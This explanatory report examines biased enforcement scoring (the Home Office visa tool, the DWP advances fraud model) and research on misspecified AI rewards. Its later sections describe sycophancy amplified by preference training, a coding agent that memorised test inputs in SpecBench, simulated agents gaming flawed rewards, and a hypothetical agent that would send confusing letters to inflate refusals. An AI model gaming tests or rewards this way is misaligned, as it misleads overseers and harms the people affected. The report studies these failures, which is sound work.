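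About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. This difference fits the charity's argument but does not prove it, because the red applications may have been weaker. To measure the effect of the rating, the Home Office could have hidden it from some caseworkers and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. The government's immigration inspector provided some other evidence that ratings influenced decisions, reporting in 2017 that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool".

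The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but stopped using it on 7 August 2020, before the case was heard, so no court decided whether the loop existed. It said caseworkers would not consider nationality while it redesigned the process. Removing refusals from the adverse events would have broken the most direct loop, although the number of recorded overstays can also depend on whom immigration officers look for.

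### Britain's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to support people until their first regular benefit payment. In its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department says the model's target is "based on historic Advances outcome data". It withholds most details of the data under an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention.

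The model sends high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. Staff also receive some randomly chosen low-risk requests, and DWP does not tell them the score or that the model made the referral. This helps guard against the confirmation bias alleged in the visa case.

An internal analysis by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The DWP later published *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment covering the year to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred them and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that staff refused to pay.

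| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

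DWP treats it as a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. It was therefore satisfied with the results for couples and for people who had reported an illness, but promised to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality.

This rule can hide a problem. Referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people, which suggests that the model refers couples on much weaker grounds. By the logic of the outcome test, it should refer far fewer couples. The outcome test can mislead, as in the example of the imaginary drivers, but a difference this large should be explained.

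The choice of measure matters even more for non-UK nationals. Their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, so the model passes the outcome test. But because the model referred them 2.27 times as often, they were also at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred. Amsterdam chose this second measure, and reworked its model because of a gap of just under twofold between Western and non-Western applicants.

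DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. One reason was that a DWP referral matters much less than one in Amsterdam, which could lead to a home visit. If staff approved a referred request, the claimant typically got the money one day later than someone no fraud check had flagged.

The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, describes its inquiry in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It closed the inquiry in August 2026 after DWP assured it that the model did not use nationality as a risk factor. That assurance does not explain the gap in referrals, because other facts about a claim can be related to nationality, as they were in Amsterdam.

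The larger weakness is that staff decisions determine both what counts as fraud and whether a referral counts as correct. If staff refuse non-UK nationals on weaker evidence, the model's referrals of them will look more accurate than they are. Hiding the score from staff doesn't prevent this, because they can still see the claim. DWP has no independent measure to check their decisions against. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told Parliament that the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances. It can say only that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024-25.

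DWP could not test for racial bias either, because too few of the people referred by the model had answered the optional equality questions. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told Parliament the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

### The agencies' case for scoring

Agencies can reply that caseworkers are biased too. Amsterdam is one of the few places to have measured this before launching a model, and it found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, Smart Check, found the decision to stop the pilot difficult because it meant going back to those caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

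Scoring can also spare people needless checks. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every applicant, and DWP used to require all Universal Credit claimants to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. DWP now estimates that its model is 2.9 times as effective as random sampling at finding fraudulent requests. At that rate, checking about 345 high-risk requests would find as many fraudulent ones as checking 1,000 at random. Even Rotterdam's weak model would have needed only about 667 investigations to match the results of 1,000 random ones.

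These savings are real if the alternative is to check everyone or to choose at random. Amsterdam compared its model with its own caseworkers, which is a harder test, and the model's advantage disappeared in live use. The savings are also unevenly shared. If Rotterdam had picked a tenth of its claimants at random, a migrant mother would have had a 10% chance of being investigated. In the journalists' test, people given her traits had a 26% chance of scoring above the threshold. She could therefore be worse off under the model even if the city investigated fewer people overall.

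DWP's model has had modest results so far. Over three years it led staff to reject about 7,000 requests and directly saved less than £5 million, according to Schofield. He credits the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost, and the department did not say.

DWP is testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the results were for each protected group. The minister replied that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no figures by group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

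The new model should be easier to check than the one for advances. DWP already examines a statistical sample of Universal Credit claims each year, from which it estimates that overpayments made up about 8.5% of its spending on the benefit in 2025-26. It could run the model on that sample and see whether it flags the incorrect claims, including those made by people nobody had suspected.

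## Experiments with AI systems trained on misspecified rewards

The fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam could only score people who had already applied for benefits. Developers of language models, by contrast, often train a system to produce whatever scores highest on an objective learned from human judgements. If the judgements are skewed, such a system may do more than copy the skew, because it can search for answers that nobody has judged. Several controlled experiments have tested when this happens, though they mostly used artificial rewards or reviewers' preferences instead of a real agency's records.

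### From judgements to a reward model

Training on human judgements usually has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a reviewer picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to give every answer a score, r, so that differences in score predict the reviewers' choices.
3. They use the scores to improve the language model. In best-of-n sampling, it writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

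The second step commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If reviewers prefer A in 75% of comparisons, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's.

A record of past decisions could replace the reviewers. A welfare office might treat every claim that investigators opened as "preferred" to a similar claim they passed over, and a social media company could do the same with posts that moderators removed and posts they left up. The reward model would then learn the investigators' or moderators' habits, and several objectives might fit those habits. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* studied judges in Texas and, for each one, looked for a set of decision rules that matched the judge's record about equally well.

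### How training magnifies a lean in the judgements

The closest experimental parallel to a biased record concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from reviewers' choices to the trained model's behaviour. In their idealised version of reinforcement learning, the chance of an answer y after training is proportional to

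(original chance of y) × e^(β r(y))

where β is the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If reviewers prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, the agreeing answer scores about 0.41 higher. Training at β = 1 then raises the share of agreeing answers to 27%, and training at β = 10 raises it to 94%. If reviewers prefer the correction in 60% of comparisons, training at β = 10 cuts the share to 0.4%. The same optimisation can therefore almost remove a fault or make it almost universal, depending on which answer reviewers prefer.

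A few firm judgements can outweigh many weak ones. If reviewers prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but correction 99% of the time in a tenth, the average difference in score slightly favours correction. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs at the start also changes little under moderate optimisation.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

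The reviewers' bias is a target error if developers want truthful answers, and a reward model that predicted the reviewers' judgments perfectly would still have it. As with enforcement records, random errors do less damage than a consistent bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the reward model is likely to absorb such a bias, and that collecting more data does not reliably prevent it from growing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how a mild imbalance towards longer answers becomes a strong link between length and reward. The paper tries to remove such biases by changing the weight of individual comparisons and retraining.

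*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that a reward model carries over values from the language model that developers built it on. An agency that corrected the skewed labels in its records could therefore still end up with a biased objective.

### Does a more capable system do more harm?

Experiments with coding agents suggest that greater capability can reduce the gap between a target and the intended outcome. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required.

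Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the task. Among the worst runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Instead of a working compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line program that had memorised the test inputs. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

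Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a target without achieving what the target is meant to measure. Some of the gap may be incompetence, since an agent could try to make the features work together and fail. The memorising compiler is clearer evidence of gaming. The agents also had a specification that described the intended outcome, and a stronger model can understand and follow a specification better. An AI system that learned only from arrests would not have one.

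In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and a video game. In five cases, more capable agents scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the agent passed a certain size.

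In one traffic simulation, the true aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small agents learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged. Suppose that 19 cars are travelling at 100 km/h and that a 20th would slow everyone to 90 by merging. If the 20th car stays still, its passengers never arrive, but the average speed is 95 km/h, so the reward is higher than if it had merged.

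A flawed reward did not always cause harm. In the video game *Riverraid*, the flawed reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and so scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still. The outcome depended on whether the best available way to raise the flawed reward also raised the true one.

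The sudden drops make it risky to extrapolate from weaker systems. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in language models. In its training environment, visible reward hacking appeared only in models large enough to predict what the evaluator would accept. Testing for that ability might help developers anticipate reward hacking, though the threshold may not hold in other environments.

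### When the true score rises and then falls

A learned reward can also fail because the reward model has not learned the judgements well enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human reviewers with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, optimised a language model against those models, and checked the results with the gold model.

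The gold score first rose and then fell, even while the learned score kept rising. Write d for how far the optimised model has moved from the original, measured as the square root of a standard statistical distance called the KL divergence. The gold score then follows

- d(a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at d = a/b. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, it would peak when the system picked the best of about 147 answers, and the whole gain would disappear at about 24 million.

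The labels in this experiment had no target error, because they came from the gold model that defined the truth. The learned reward model had only a capability error, but this became a target error for the language model trained on its scores. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score, as expected if the original problem was a capability error.

Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but did not overshoot more than smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

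How much do extra comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. This fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. Data therefore bring sharply diminishing returns. If M is the limiting factor, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion.

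The proof assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about how good the answers were. Enforcement records usually break this assumption, because investigators open cases that already look suspicious. An agency therefore could not use the formula to calculate how many past cases it needs.

More detailed judgements may help more than additional ones. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared a reward model trained on an expert model's written feedback with one trained only on the expert model's numerical scores. The language model over-optimised the scores-only version within 200 training steps, and again after each update. This suggests a record that includes an officer's reasons might be a safer target than a bare "arrest" or "no arrest", if the reasons are honest.

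### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An AI system can also fail by giving different answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

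Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

The tests covered science, general knowledge, coding and safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, though that last trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias.

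Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Their benchmarks had clear correct answers and, by their own account, no meaningful error in the reward, so the results cannot show how common target errors are.

Variance is a capability error, but bias, a consistent mistake, can be either a capability error or a target error. A face matcher that always fails to recognise the same woman, for example, has a bias that is a capability error. Hägele and colleagues therefore split bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the intended one. Only the second gap is a target error. They worry that it would become the main source of error as more capable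 models eliminated the others.

A benchmark built on biased records would hide that change. In the neighbourhood where the true burglary risk is 20% but the records show 8%, one model's estimates might average 12% and typically vary by 3 points between runs, while a better model's might average 8% and vary by 1 point.

| | Squared error against the records | Share from variance | Squared error against the truth | Share from variance |
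|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 25 | 36% | 73 | 12% |
| Better model | 1 | 100% | 145 | Under 1% |

The better model's only fault is slight inconsistency when judged against the enforcement records, but it is consistently wrong about the truth, and its error is larger than the first model's.

Inconsistency still matters to the people affected. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) asked AI systems to decide consumer complaints and reworded each complaint without changing its facts. The systems made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. With few cases, this inconsistency can look like a difference between groups, so an auditor should ask the same question several times before concluding that a system is biased.

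### Models that learn from courts and agencies

Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, also trained a model directly on institutional decisions, using 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city. The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It read clerks' notes, charges and facts about the defendant, and predicted what would happen at the next hearing. It scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for guesses based on how common each outcome was.

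The researchers changed one fact about a defendant at a time to see what the model had learned. Changing the number of earlier cases moved its predictions most, by an average of 0.32 percentage points, while changing race moved them by 0.09 points. The model predicted that Black defendants were more likely to have a public defender appointed and to have a judge find probable cause, meaning enough evidence for the case to continue.

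The small effect of race is only partly reassuring. The test kept a defendant's earlier cases the same, so the model could still reflect uneven policing through the number of those cases, even if it barely responds to race itself. Rosen and Culotta had no independent measure of what should have happened and did not compare error rates between groups. They intend the model for oversight and say nobody should use it to decide cases.

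The model is already somewhat useful for finding failures in the court process. In one domestic abuse case, it predicted with 99.5% confidence that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court made no such order. The clerk's note explained that nobody had given the court the victim's details. The disagreement between the model and the record exposed this failure, though a developer interested only in accuracy would have counted the disagreement as the model's mistake.

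Refugee cases give stronger evidence that a model can learn an institution's quirks. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta trained models on Canadian decisions and found that their accuracy came mainly from the hearing date and, above all, the judge's identity. When they kept only the decisions of six judges, three who granted asylum often and three who rarely or never did, the models did even better, as one would expect if they were learning the judges' habits.

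*When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (2025) points out that outcomes should vary when the facts do, so different grant rates are not always unfair. To separate the judge's effect from differences between cases, *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) compares the estimated chance of asylum under the judge assigned to a US case with the chance under another judge who held hearings on the same day. Where those chances differ widely, a model that reproduces past decisions will also reproduce the effect of which judge each case happened to get.

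Asking a general-purpose language model for a decision is a different test, because the model wasn't trained on the institution's records. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing demographic details altered the decisions of 11 models 2.2% of the time on average, which is within random noise. Cues about authority altered them 5.8% of the time. Criminal justice questions produced almost no changes of any kind.

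*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found small demographic effects in hiring tests of models trained only on ordinary text, and much larger effects after further training to follow human preferences. The later models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. Experiments with human employers had found the opposite preference on race, so the models had not simply inherited employers' past behaviour. An agency would have to test the finished model, because it could not predict the model's biases from the original training text or its own records.

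### Treating a stated reward as evidence

If a reward is likely to be wrong, an AI system could treat it as a clue to what its designers want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose this for robots. They assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind. The chance of a designer stating reward s when the intended reward is w is then proportional to

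e^(k × V)

where V is how good the resulting behaviour would be, judged by w, in the setting the designer had in mind. The constant k represents how skilled the designer is. Multiplying this chance by the prior probability of each possible w, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the probability that w is what the designer meant.

In the main example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target while keeping off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt paths, so her reward does not mention lava. Suppose she can state only "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass", and k is 1. A reward matching her intention would produce behaviour worth 2 points, and the other would produce behaviour worth 0. The robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses about what she wants, and she states "prefer dirt".

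| What Alice might want | Chance that she would state "prefer dirt" | Probability after she states it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer dirt, lava is harmless | 88% | 47% |
| Prefer dirt, avoid lava | 88% | 47% |
| Prefer grass, lava is harmless | 12% | 6% |

Her statement nearly rules out a preference for grass but gives no evidence about lava. If a shortcut across lava would gain 5 points when lava is harmless and lose 100 when it isn't, it would lose about 44 points on average, so the robot should go around. A robot that took the stated reward literally would cross. In the simulations, cautious planning based on this method avoided lava even when the designer had not given the robot a way to label it.

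Applying the method to Rotterdam's fraud labels would help show where the labels are a poor guide to young people. The training data included very few of them, so the labels give little evidence of what the city wanted for that group. A system that took this into account would treat its scores for young claimants as uncertain and refer their cases to a person.

To draw that conclusion, the system would need to know how each case entered the record, for example through a tip, a random check or a campaign against one group. Many agencies do not keep this information in a usable form. The system would also need a plausible list of things the agency might want, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it cannot get this list from the record.

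The harder requirement is that the record has served the agency's real aim reasonably well in familiar cases. Alice watched her robot and would have changed a reward that sent it across the grass. Nobody designed arrest records as an objective, and they combine the choices of many officers with different aims. Inverse reward design protects against errors in unfamiliar situations, but not against a bias that was present all along. If police had searched one group on weak grounds for years and nobody had objected, the method would treat those searches as evidence of what the force wanted.

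Asking officials directly could help. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer chooses between rewards that the system has selected so that the choice reveals as much as possible about the true one. This worked substantially better than the original inverse reward design method in the paper's tests. A tax agency could compare a program that finds overclaimed credits with one that finds all unreported tax, see whom each would audit, and then choose between them.

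### Where the comparison with enforcement breaks down

A classifier that matches a biased list more and more closely ends up as wrong as the list, but no worse. The error of an agent that searches for a high score has no such limit, because the agent can reach behaviour that appears nowhere in the record, where the reward may be badly wrong. Its true score can therefore end up lower than before training.

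Scoring systems fall somewhere between the two when an agency acts only on the highest scores. Rotterdam chose about one claimant in 30 each year, which was much like keeping the best of 30 answers. Gao and colleagues show the effect of such selection when a score is the true value plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. If the true value and the noise vary equally, then on average half of the amount by which someone's score exceeds the mean is noise. For example, if the average risk is 20% and a claimant scores 60%, the claimant's expected risk is 40%. Picking high scorers still helps, but less than the scores suggest.

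Selecting claims by score amplifies a bias linked to a group. If investigators choose a claim from one neighbourhood over an otherwise equal claim from elsewhere 60% of the time, a model that copied them would do the same. A model that always opened the claim with the higher score would choose that neighbourhood every time. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score does no harm, however inaccurate the scores become, because the ranking stays the same.

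A scoring model can only choose among real claimants, but an agent that can act has more ways to exploit a flawed record. Suppose the US tax agency, which usually refuses a credit when its letter goes unanswered, rewarded an agent for each refusal. The agent could write letters that are harder to understand, send them to old addresses or set shorter deadlines. Each change would lead to more refusals, which the agency would record as successful audits, so the agent would appear to be improving.
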